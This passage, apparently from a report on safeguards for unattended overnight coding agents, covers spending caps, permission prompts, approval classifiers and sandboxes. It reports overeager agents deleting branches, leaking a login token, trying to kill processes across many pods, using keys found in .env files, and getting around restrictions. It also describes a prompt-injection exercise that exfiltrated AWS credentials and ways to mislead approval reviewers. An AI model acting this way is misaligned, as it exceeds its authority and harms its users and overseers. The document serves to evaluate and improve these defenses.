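Spending can go slightly over a provider's limit, just as it can with a cap that checks after each call. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* confirms this for the company's own limits. OpenAI warns that its limits take time to spread through its systems and that it may process some extra calls in the meantime.

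This hardly matters for one agent, but a hundred agents could each have a call in progress when the total reaches the limit. If the agents were all near the end of sessions like the 400-turn example, those calls would add about $17 with working caches, or $409 if every cache had expired.

A fault at the provider can cause a longer delay. In a January 2026 notice reproduced by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), Anthropic said that during a billing outage it was slow to cut off customers who had run out of credit or reached their spending limits. An overnight run should therefore have its own cap, with the provider's limit as a good second defense.

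The monthly reset also makes these limits less useful overnight. A $600 limit lets a runaway loop spend all $600 on the first night of the month, but by the last night, earlier spending may have left too little for an ordinary job. Refusing calls also doesn't end a loop that runs forever. The one-line Ralph loop would keep relaunching Claude Code at no cost while Anthropic refused its calls, then start spending again when the new month began.

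### Automatic top-ups

Anthropic refuses calls once prepaid credits run out, so a small balance can serve as a spending limit. But Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes auto-reload, which buys more credits whenever the balance falls to an amount the customer chooses. If the account refills to $50 whenever it drops to $10, a loop that spends $600 triggers 15 purchases of $40 each, and the balance never runs out. A spend limit of $200 would stop the loop at about $200, with or without auto-reload.

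OpenAI turns auto-reload on by default when a customer sets up prepaid billing. Customers can set a monthly limit on these automatic purchases, which might have helped Albergotti and Jenkins, whose accounts kept refilling. The limit doesn't stop a customer's software from using credits already in the account, so with a balance of $100 and a monthly recharge limit of $50, a loop can still spend $150.

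Turning off auto-reload doesn't create an exact limit at OpenAI either. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to treat the balance as an instant cutoff, because calls may continue for a while after the money runs out. OpenAI records the excess as a negative balance and deducts it from the next purchase.

Subscribers can run into the same problem if they turn on paid usage credits. Anthropic then lets work continue beyond the plan's allowance until spending reaches the monthly limit. Without a limit, work continues until the credits run out, and if auto-reload is on, they may never run out. For company plans, OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a workspace budget that can pause metered ChatGPT use. This budget is separate from API spending, so an agent with an API key could spend outside it.

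### Caps on cloud services

A model provider's limit doesn't cover servers or other paid services that an agent starts. For years, the large cloud companies mostly offered spending alerts. *The Sky's the Limit* (theburningmonk, 2023) pointed out that an AWS budget could reveal unusual spending early but didn't shut anything down.

In March 2026, Google introduced monthly spending caps for Gemini API projects in AI Studio, its site for developers. PPC Land (2026) connects this to a billing fault seven months earlier that produced erroneous charges, some above $70,000. On 28 July, in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, Google product manager Nambi (2026) announced a public preview of spend caps in Google Cloud's billing system. Nambi says the caps take effect within minutes for AI services, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours.

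According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month, and only four services qualify: the Gemini API, Google's platform for building agents, and two services that run customers' code. Once a cap is reached, Google lets requests already in progress finish and charges for any spending over the cap. The caps don't cover ordinary rented servers, so one wouldn't have stopped the agent that tried to scan DN42.

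Manually lifting a Google cap removes it for the rest of the month unless the user sets a higher amount. A developer who lifts the cap one afternoon to finish a job could therefore leave that night's run unprotected. If nobody lifts it, Google restores the service automatically at the start of the next month, according to the documentation. Nambi's announcement said instead that the block would stay until someone removed it, which would be safer if a loop were still retrying.

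There is little outside evidence on how well the caps work. The Japanese reseller G-gen tested one in late July, and both the alerts and the shutdown worked, even on a reseller's account, although Google excludes such accounts (*Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, 2026). A user complained in *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026) that a Gemini cap had missed €290 in search charges attached to €10 of model use. Nobody has confirmed the complaint, and it predates the July feature.

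AWS announced spending limits on 16 September 2026 and has so far released them to only some customers. When a project reaches its limit, AWS pauses the whole project and stops all its resources, a much broader shutdown than Google's. A customer can set limits on up to ten projects. The lowest limit allowed is $20 or AWS's estimate of the month's likely spending, whichever is higher, so someone running many servers has to stop some of them before setting a low limit.

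AWS intends the feature mainly for experiments, learning and sandboxes. It permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer takes no action for 90 days. Customers can also have AWS shut down the most expensive resources about four days before it expects spending to reach the limit. This option is better suited to gradual overspending than to a loop that uses up the limit in one night. If the shutdown includes a custom model on reserved capacity, AWS deletes the model's weights and the customer has to train it again.

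### The argument for hard limits by default

Most of these limits protect only customers who know about them and turn them on. Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services with metered billing should stop at a set amount by default. He writes that coding agents make it easy to start software that costs money, and that a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who reads it in the morning. He would let customers remove the cap by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for further charges.

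The usual objection to hard spending limits is that a business may prefer a large bill to a service that stops. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would rather have errors than a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but he offers no data. The better choice depends on how much an interruption costs. An online shop that earns $5,000 an hour would lose $40,000 in sales during an eight-hour shutdown, while a hobby project might lose nothing.

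This is a good reason to let a business remove the cap, but a weak reason to leave it off by default. The shop probably has someone who reads billing settings and can remove the cap. A beginner who has just given an agent a payment card may not know that a limit exists. The web host Vercel has already taken Willison's side for one of its products. Vercel's *Spend Management now pauses production deployments by default* says that, unless customers change the setting, their live sites now go offline when spending reaches the amount they set.

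Choosing the right limit is harder. theburningmonk lists this difficulty as a separate objection, and a universal default would be too low for some customers and too high for others. Anthropic's tiers are one way to handle this, starting customers without much history on a low cap and raising it later, but they give the least protection where the possible losses are largest.

A live application and an overnight agent can have separate limits if they use separate projects and keys. In the July case they shared keys, so a hard limit would have cut off the developer's application as well as the agent's scripts. A hard organization-wide limit would cut off both even if the keys were separate, because it covers every project.

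### Databricks' daily and monthly limits

Employers face a similar choice when they set limits for their staff. Databricks, a data and AI company where thousands of engineers use coding agents, at first gave each engineer a single monthly limit. *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend* (Agrawal, Cao and colleagues) gives $500 as an example, though its dollar figures are illustrative. Between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached the limit each month and had to ask for more. Increases were permanent, so an engineer who needed more for one project kept the higher limit afterwards, and a later mistake could cost more.

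Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a single spending limit wouldn't work, because one low enough to catch a few hours of accidental spending would keep interrupting ordinary work. Databricks therefore introduced a small daily limit for accidents and a larger monthly one for sustained heavy use.

When an engineer has used about 90% of the daily limit, they get a message in Slack, the company's chat program, with a button to confirm that the spending is intentional. Each click raises the daily limit by a fixed amount, and engineers can do this as often as they need. Only a manager can raise the monthly limit, usually for one, three or six months, after which it returns to normal.

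Suppose the monthly limit is $2,000 and the daily limit and each step are $150. An engineer who spreads the $2,000 over 22 working days spends about $91 a day and never sees the message. If that engineer's agent gets stuck at 2 a.m., the message arrives at $135 and nobody responds. As Agrawal and colleagues write, "an unattended cron job cannot click a Slack button" (a cron job is a scheduled task). The gateway refuses further calls at $150, so the engineer loses $150, whereas the monthly limit alone might have let the loop spend most of the $2,000.

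They describe two ways the limit can rise, which weakens this guarantee. A scheduled program raises an engineer's limit automatically, at most once a day, when spending gets close to it. If that happened during the night, the loop could spend $300. Engineers can also raise the limit themselves through an internal website or a command-line tool. A coding agent can run commands, and Agrawal and colleagues don't explain what would stop one from using the tool under its owner's login.

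Scripts with their own keys, like those in the July case, would bypass the gateway and both limits.

### What a daily limit does to a legitimate overnight job

The gateway can't distinguish a useful job from a stuck one, so it stops both at the same amount. Databricks reduces the problem by resetting the daily limit each evening, when its engineers use the agents least. A job that starts after the reset has the full $150 available. The 400-turn session from the first section would cost about $53 with caching and output included, so two such sessions could finish within the limit. A $400 job would stop at $150, or at $300 with the automatic increase, and stay stopped until its owner woke up.

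An engineer might want to approve the extra spending before going to bed, but the button becomes available only near the limit. The engineer can instead ask a manager for a higher monthly limit, which raises the daily steps in proportion. At five times the usual monthly limit, the step in the example would be $750, which is enough for the $400 job, but a runaway loop could also spend all of it. The higher limit therefore puts another $600 at risk every night to avoid a delay in which the engineer loses a few hours, provided the agent saves its work as it goes.

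Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes software that lets companies using Claude set similar limits. An administrator can give each developer a daily, weekly or monthly cap, and the gateway checks it on every request. The daily cap resets at midnight UTC. That is 4 p.m. in California in winter, but in London it falls during the night, so a run there from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. can use two days' allowances. By default, the gateway lets requests through if it can't reach the database that records spending. An administrator can make it block them, but then a database fault would stop every overnight job.

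Databricks sells the gateway it recommends, and its account has no figures for accidental spending before and after the change. Agrawal and colleagues predict that only a handful of engineers will reach the daily limit each month, and say that engineers have stopped rationing their use of AI. Databricks repeats the claim about rationing in a later Mynavi News column and argues that a uniform cap would have stopped the people who get the most out of the tools. That is plausible, but heavy spending alone doesn't show that someone is using the tools well.

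### Other employers, and the worry that caps discourage useful work

Apple is reportedly setting a stricter limit, with a hard cap of $200 a day on each engineer's AI use, and may limit other staff to $25, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 November 2026 cited in Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*. At the prices used here, $200 would pay for three of the 400-turn sessions, so the cap still allows a good deal of overnight work. It would also have stopped the disputed $6,000 loop at $200, provided that all its sessions counted towards the same person's cap.

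Ramp, which sells expense-management software, instead bars employees from using the most advanced models for certain tasks that loop overnight, such as preparing a daily news briefing, its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew for *A survival guide for your AI bills*. This reduces the price of each token but doesn't limit how many a loop can use. It can even backfire, because a cheaper model may use many more tokens if it has to keep repeating the work, another expert warns in the article.

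The companies disagree about how caps affect useful work, and each is describing its own policy. Roast, a marketing agency that has capped its staff's tokens since March, says the limit stopped some people from using AI for repetitive jobs that ordinary software could do. Digiday gives the opposing argument, that companies should experiment freely while tokens are cheap because a strict limit could discourage creative uses. No company has published a controlled comparison, such as giving similar teams different caps and measuring both waste and finished work. Most of Digiday's examples are marketing agencies, whose staff may use AI very differently from a developer with an agent running overnight.

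Some employers review the work of employees who reach their spending limit instead of cutting them off. At Brainlabs, another agency, employees show their work to a department head, who decides whether to move them to a higher limit. This lets people who are doing good work continue, but an agent that reaches the limit overnight has to stop until the review can happen in the morning.

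## Approving each action, skipping approval, or letting a model approve

Spending limits don't stop an unattended agent from taking an action its user would have refused, such as deleting a database, which may cost only a few cents in tokens. The traditional safeguard is the permission prompt, but a prompt at 2 a.m. halts an interactive session until the user wakes up. Removing the prompts keeps the agent working, but the user no longer gets to approve its actions before they run.

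The first prompt would probably come long before 2 a.m. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI, of which 720 needed approval. At that rate, about one in 14, a night of 400 actions would produce about 29 prompts.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that when a script launches Claude Code non-interactively, the run now starts in manual mode unless the user chooses another. Claude Code denies any action that would need approval, and the agent carries on without it. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' experiment, the agent used up all its attempts this way because it didn't have permission to write files.

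### What a 93% approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and approval fatigue appeared within weeks of launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show that, because most requests are for routine commands and deserve approval. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 99%. Someone who approves every request without reading it stops none of the dangerous actions, but their approval rate is only one percentage point higher.

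Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the choice of design, so the comparison is weak evidence of how carefully they read permission prompts.

An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

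The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers whose own files are at risk may well catch more than 13.6%. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the prompts accumulated, and that decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue.

Anthropic found that experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users use full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, which implies roughly 40% for experienced users, and describes the increase in interruptions as small. Letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong can be sensible while the developer is awake. Overnight, even a developer who has worked this way safely for months loses the main safeguard, which is being there to step in.

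### What skip-permissions mode risks

Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in skip-permissions mode. Even in that mode, any rule the user has written to deny an action still applies, and Claude Code asks before certain deletions, such as one of the user's whole home directory. If nobody answers that prompt in a terminal within two minutes, Claude Code now denies the deletion and the agent continues. The check covers two common deletion commands and can miss some uses of them, so it doesn't replace a sandbox.

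Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several entries in the company's internal incident log. Agents deleted remote git branches after misinterpreting an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. In another case, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

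Anthropic calls this behavior *overeager*. The agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, or follow a *prompt injection*, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. Finally, a model could pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic doesn't currently see this in practice.

An agent can do more damage when it has access to shared systems. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked the commands. Skip-permissions mode would presumably have let them run.

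Anthropic chose these cases from its own records as illustrations, so they show what can happen but not how often. Anthropic has also seen its models get around restrictions to complete a task, so an instruction in the prompt is weak protection by itself.

### Allow-lists

A developer can instead approve certain commands in advance and run Claude Code in `dontAsk` mode, which denies everything else that would need a prompt and never waits for input. File reads inside the project and read-only commands still run. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code itself, rather than the model, enforces these rules, so the agent can't override them.

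This works well for predictable jobs, such as fixing test failures with tools the project already uses. It works less well when the agent needs something the developer didn't foresee. For example, if the list omits the package installer, the agent may be unable to install a library it needs overnight. The best guide to what the list should include is a record of what similar daytime runs needed. OpenAI's *Auto-review* suggests having Codex analyze its past sessions before the user changes any permissions.

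People often make their lists of allowed commands too broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, such as anything that starts with `python`, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command starting with `python`. Lists this broad give the agent almost as much freedom as skip-permissions mode.

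### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier model handles permission prompts in place of the user. Anthropic released it on 24 March 2026, according to Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's own *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview offered first to Team customers. It is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, but not for non-interactive runs, so an overnight script has to request it with `--permission-mode auto`.

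| Action | What happens in an interactive terminal session |
|---|---|
| Reading a file in the project | It runs |
| First read of a file outside the project | Claude Code asks the user |
| Editing a file in the project | It runs, unless the file is protected, such as git's internal data |
| A command with a narrow allow rule, such as `npm test` | It runs |
| Any other shell command, a web request or a new subagent | The classifier decides |
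| An action with a rule that requires asking | Claude Code asks the user |
| An action with a rule that denies it | Claude Code blocks it |

Two of the rows show that a session in auto mode can still stall overnight. Anthropic doesn't show the prompt about outside files in non-interactive or background runs. In an interactive session, a developer could trigger and answer it before going to bed. For anything the agent must not do at night, a deny rule is safer than a rule that requires approval, because the agent can continue after a denial.

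By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside servers. It allows the agent to install libraries the project already lists and to push code to the project's repository. The agent can now push even to the default branch, which many teams treat as the official version of their code. A developer who wants to review the night's work before it reaches the repository can add a deny rule for pushing.

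Auto mode doesn't limit spending either. Anthropic lets the agent read a project's `.env` file and use a key it finds there with the matching service. In the July case, a Codex session did much the same with its developer's OpenAI and Google keys. Auto mode's classifier might have blocked this because the user never asked for it, but the default rules don't clearly forbid it.

The classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's instruction file. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving something. It also withholds the results of earlier actions because they may contain a prompt injection. Without this information, the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job number in a real list or made it up.

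If the user has said "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But Anthropic warns that the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the instruction during a long overnight run. A deny rule still applies after compaction because it doesn't depend on the conversation. If the user says "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the classifier still won't allow a force push, which overwrites the branch's history.

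### Twenty refusals in one night

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode in interactive sessions and goes back to asking the user. At launch, a non-interactive run ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action.

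In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. At that rate, it would make 20 wrongful blocks in about 5,000 checked actions. A 400-turn session with one checked action per turn would have one or two wrongful blocks. A hundred subagents with 50 checked actions each would reach 20 on average, if Claude Code counts their blocks together.

Refusals tend to cluster, though. An agent that needs a server the classifier doesn't recognize may request it several times and be refused three times in a row early in the night. An interactive session then waits until morning. A non-interactive run may find another approach, but it may also keep spending on a task it can't finish, so it still needs an iteration cap or a no-progress detector.

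The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and the second reasons about any action the first has flagged. Anthropic found that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. At that rate, an overnight run would reach its twentieth refusal after about 235 checked actions. The second stage prevents most of these refusals but also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions.

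### The actions auto mode misses

Anthropic's most realistic safety test of auto mode used 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. Auto mode let about nine of them (17%) through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

If an agent makes five such attempts in a night and auto mode has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is about 61%. Using the ends of the interval around 17%, that chance is 38% or 83%. Most agents probably make far fewer than five attempts, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they occur, so the overall risk of a run is unknown.

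In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't authorized it to rewrite the branch's history. Developers can reduce this risk by writing precise instructions and adding deny rules for actions they don't want the agent to take overnight.

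| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. When Apollo tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen, the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which is good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the known examples. But these attacks were deliberately malicious, whereas an overeager agent may do something that looks like ordinary work.

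In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. The human testers caught only six of those 116, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943. This suggests that a tired reviewer adds almost nothing to the classifier. A well-rested developer reviewing one important deployment could add much more, but the experiment didn't test that.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary night in auto mode.

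Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models, and none succeeded. The result is encouraging for people using those models, but the success rate was only 0.09% even when Claude ran in skip-permissions mode, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to improve.

Independent testing by Ji and colleagues found much higher miss rates with requests that left the target or scope ambiguous (Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Shall We Approve?*, 2026). *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that auto mode missed as many as 81% of dangerous actions in this testing, and that the classifier never reviewed 36.8% of actions.

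The 81% and 17% figures are compatible. Anthropic itself identified ambiguity about what the user has authorized as the weakness, and a test full of ambiguous requests will expose it more often than ordinary use. The stress test also came before some of the improvements. But many people write their overnight instructions quickly at the end of the day, so ambiguous requests are not unusual.

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. By August, Anthropic claimed that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it kept its advice about important production changes. Nobody is awake to review each action during an overnight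 run, so the practical options are auto mode, a strict allow-list or leaving the risky step until morning.

### Codex's reviewer

Codex starts from a different default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that usually limits the agent to the current project and turns off network access. As of May 2026, OpenAI offered three main approval policies:

- `untrusted` asks before running any command outside a trusted set.
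- `on-request` lets the agent work inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further.
- `never` doesn't ask at all.

Choosing `never` alone leaves the sandbox in place. Full access, Codex's equivalent of skip-permissions mode, combines `never` with a separate setting that turns the sandbox off. A developer can therefore run Codex overnight without prompts and with the sandbox on, as long as the job doesn't need anything outside the sandbox.

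With `on-request`, the user can also let a second Codex agent, called Auto-review, answer the prompts. It considers only requests to leave the sandbox. In the sample from Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 713 of 720 requests. The coding agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At three stops per 10,000 actions, a nightly run of 400 actions would stop about one night in eight.

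Auto-review approves about 99% of requests. That is higher than the human approval rate that worries Anthropic, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by its approval rate. When Trębacz and colleagues tested auto-review on synthetic overeager actions, it refused 90.3% of them. This doesn't show that it is better than auto mode, which scored 83%, because the test cases were different and the gap is well within the uncertainty of Anthropic's 52 cases.

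Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer receives some of the agent's messages and action results, and it can make read-only checks of its own. This should help it tell whether a job number is real, but it also means more text that could mislead it. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't regard it as a security guarantee.

OpenAI's Auto-review interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. It doesn't review actions the sandbox allows, so it wouldn't stop Codex from deleting the wrong file inside the project.

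In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% under full access. The approval system seems to have made a real difference here. However, Anthropic paid for the test and acknowledges that OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before publication.

### Running the command before approving it

Both companies' reviewers judge a command before it runs, and its text may reveal very little about what it will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean`, which normally deletes files that the project can easily rebuild. But the project's settings determine what it deletes, and in one of their examples it deletes the source code and its entire history. A reviewer that considers only the command would have to make the same decision in both cases.

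The Caper system runs the command first in a container with no network access. It saves a snapshot beforehand, records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts, and gives a short report to a model that acts as the approver. If the approver accepts the effects, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an agent can cause harm while carrying out a development request. They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deletes or overwrites files. They paired each of these with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version counted as a mistake. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows the agent what changed after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage.

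| System | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Hidden-tool tasks done safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | Not applicable |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper in its own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

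Auto mode prevented only about a quarter of the harm on SABER and an eighth of the harm from hidden tools. But Wu and colleagues ran it with a small GLM model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, instead of Anthropic's models, so a typical user wouldn't get these rates. The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and approver models. In that comparison, observing the effects cut the harm from hidden tools from 62.7% to 6.9%.

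A stricter approver wouldn't have solved the problem. Giving Caper's approver the whole conversation but no report of the effects reduced harm to 17.6%, but the approver also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it could tell the dangerous tool from the harmless one. The YoloFS results show why the decision needs to come before changes become permanent. The agent undid its changes in only 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and no one can take back a password once the agent has sent it out.

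The delay would hardly matter overnight. Caper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command, so 400 commands would take roughly 25 minutes longer. The network is harder to deal with because a rollback can't undo a message to an outside server. Caper therefore needs the network switched off or simulated during the trial run, but many coding jobs need real connections. Wu and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about Caper and could delay the harm until after approval. They ran each system only once per task, and they designed the hidden-tool tasks themselves to contain the kind of harm Caper detects.

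### What agents do when refused

An approval system can prevent harm, but the agent may still get little done overnight if it handles refusals badly. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The agents first ran without restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the file system read-only. Each agent attempted every task three times at each level.

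Every agent solved fewer tasks and spent more per task under the strict policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%, and its cost per solved task went from about 63 cents to about $1.85. A developer who looked only at the success rate would consider Grok the best choice for a restricted overnight run and might not expect the higher cost.

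Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strict policy forbids, which could account for up to 7.9 points of any agent's loss. Failed runs seldom stopped early; most ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. The agents saw the restrictions as ordinary system errors, with no explanation. Auto mode and Codex give the agent more information when they refuse an action, so their users may see less waste, but nobody has run the same comparison with them.

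Removing administrator rights alone cut the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex from 71.9% to 56.6%. The rest of the strict policy lowered it only slightly further, to 53.9%. If missing software caused part of the drop, a developer could avoid some of it by installing what the job needs before starting the run.

### Approval that adapts to the user

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an agent that learns when its user wants to be asked for approval. In the paper's survey of 21 software engineers, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The agent uses 13 features of a proposed action, including the size of the change and how often the user has refused similar actions, to decide whether to run it silently, run it and note it in the log, or ask the user. Fixed rules, such as a ban on editing production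 settings, apply regardless of what the agent has learned.

The test covered only 11 file changes with simulated users, and a language model decided which changes needed a check-in. For a cautious user, Hedwig asked six times and caught all four changes that needed approval. Claude Code, with the user's preferences written in its instruction file, asked twice and caught two. For a permissive user, no check-ins were necessary, but Hedwig still asked four times, and any of those requests could have stopped an overnight run.

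Learning from past approvals also assumes that people gave them deliberately. In Shukla and colleagues' design, Hedwig infers that a user who approves at least 90% of requests prefers fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve 97%, so a typical user would meet that threshold, and so would one who had stopped reading the prompts.

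## Sandboxes: what they contain and what they leave open

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, so nobody has to predict the command's effects. Approval, whether by a developer or a classifier, requires judging each command before it runs. If a harmless-looking `make clean` tries to delete files elsewhere on the computer, the operating system blocks it. But the sandbox normally allows the command to delete the project the agent is working on, because the agent needs to be able to change those files.

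### Files and network

A sandbox has a file boundary, which sets the folders a command can read or change, and a network boundary, which sets the addresses it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that each is weak without the other. With no network boundary, a command that can read an SSH key (a file that lets its owner log in to other machines) can send it anywhere. A command that can't reach the network can still edit a startup file such as `.bashrc` if there is no file boundary, and the next time the user opens a terminal, that file runs with the user's full access, including to the internet.

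In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each requested host name against a list. Any program the command starts has the same limits.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the employee's AWS login details to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted an action has little evidence of an attack here, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking access to either the file holding the login details or the outside server would have prevented the theft.

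By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including AWS credentials and SSH keys, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Users can block access to those folders by adding them to the `denyRead` setting. The default file restrictions mainly limit writing, so protection against theft depends largely on the network restrictions.

### What the 84% figure measures

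In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because Claude Code can run a sandboxed command without asking for permission. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* repeats the figure but adds no independent measurement.

The figure counts permission prompts, so it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevents. Skip-permissions mode would score even better because it removes nearly all prompts, yet it provides no containment. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe but has published no count of harmful actions with and without the sandbox. The remaining prompts also matter for an overnight user, since a run that would have produced 50 prompts would still produce eight.

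### Four forms, from lightest to heaviest

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the main options and rates how hard they are to set up.

| Form | What it isolates | Set-up effort | Ordinary work it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Shell commands, or the whole agent with a separate tool | Minimal on macOS, low on Linux | Docker, some test runners, tools that write to other folders |
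| Container | The whole agent and its tools | Medium or higher | Starting further containers, using programs on the host |
| Local virtual machine | The whole agent, on a separate operating system | High | Using programs on the host, company security monitoring |
| Disposable cloud machine | The whole agent, on someone else's computer | Almost none | Reaching local databases and private services |

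Claude Code's sandbox relies on operating-system restrictions, using Seatbelt on macOS and the free tool bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt is part of macOS, so Mac users have nothing to install. Linux users need bubblewrap and a network relay called socat, and may also have to add a system rule on recent versions of Ubuntu. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, but it works in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows.

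Docker doesn't work inside this sandbox. The JavaScript test runner Jest can hang unless the user turns off a helper program. On a Mac, several common tools, including GitHub's `gh`, may fail to verify secure connections. Users can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. Exempting `docker compose`, for example, would let the agent write a Docker configuration file and run it outside the sandbox.

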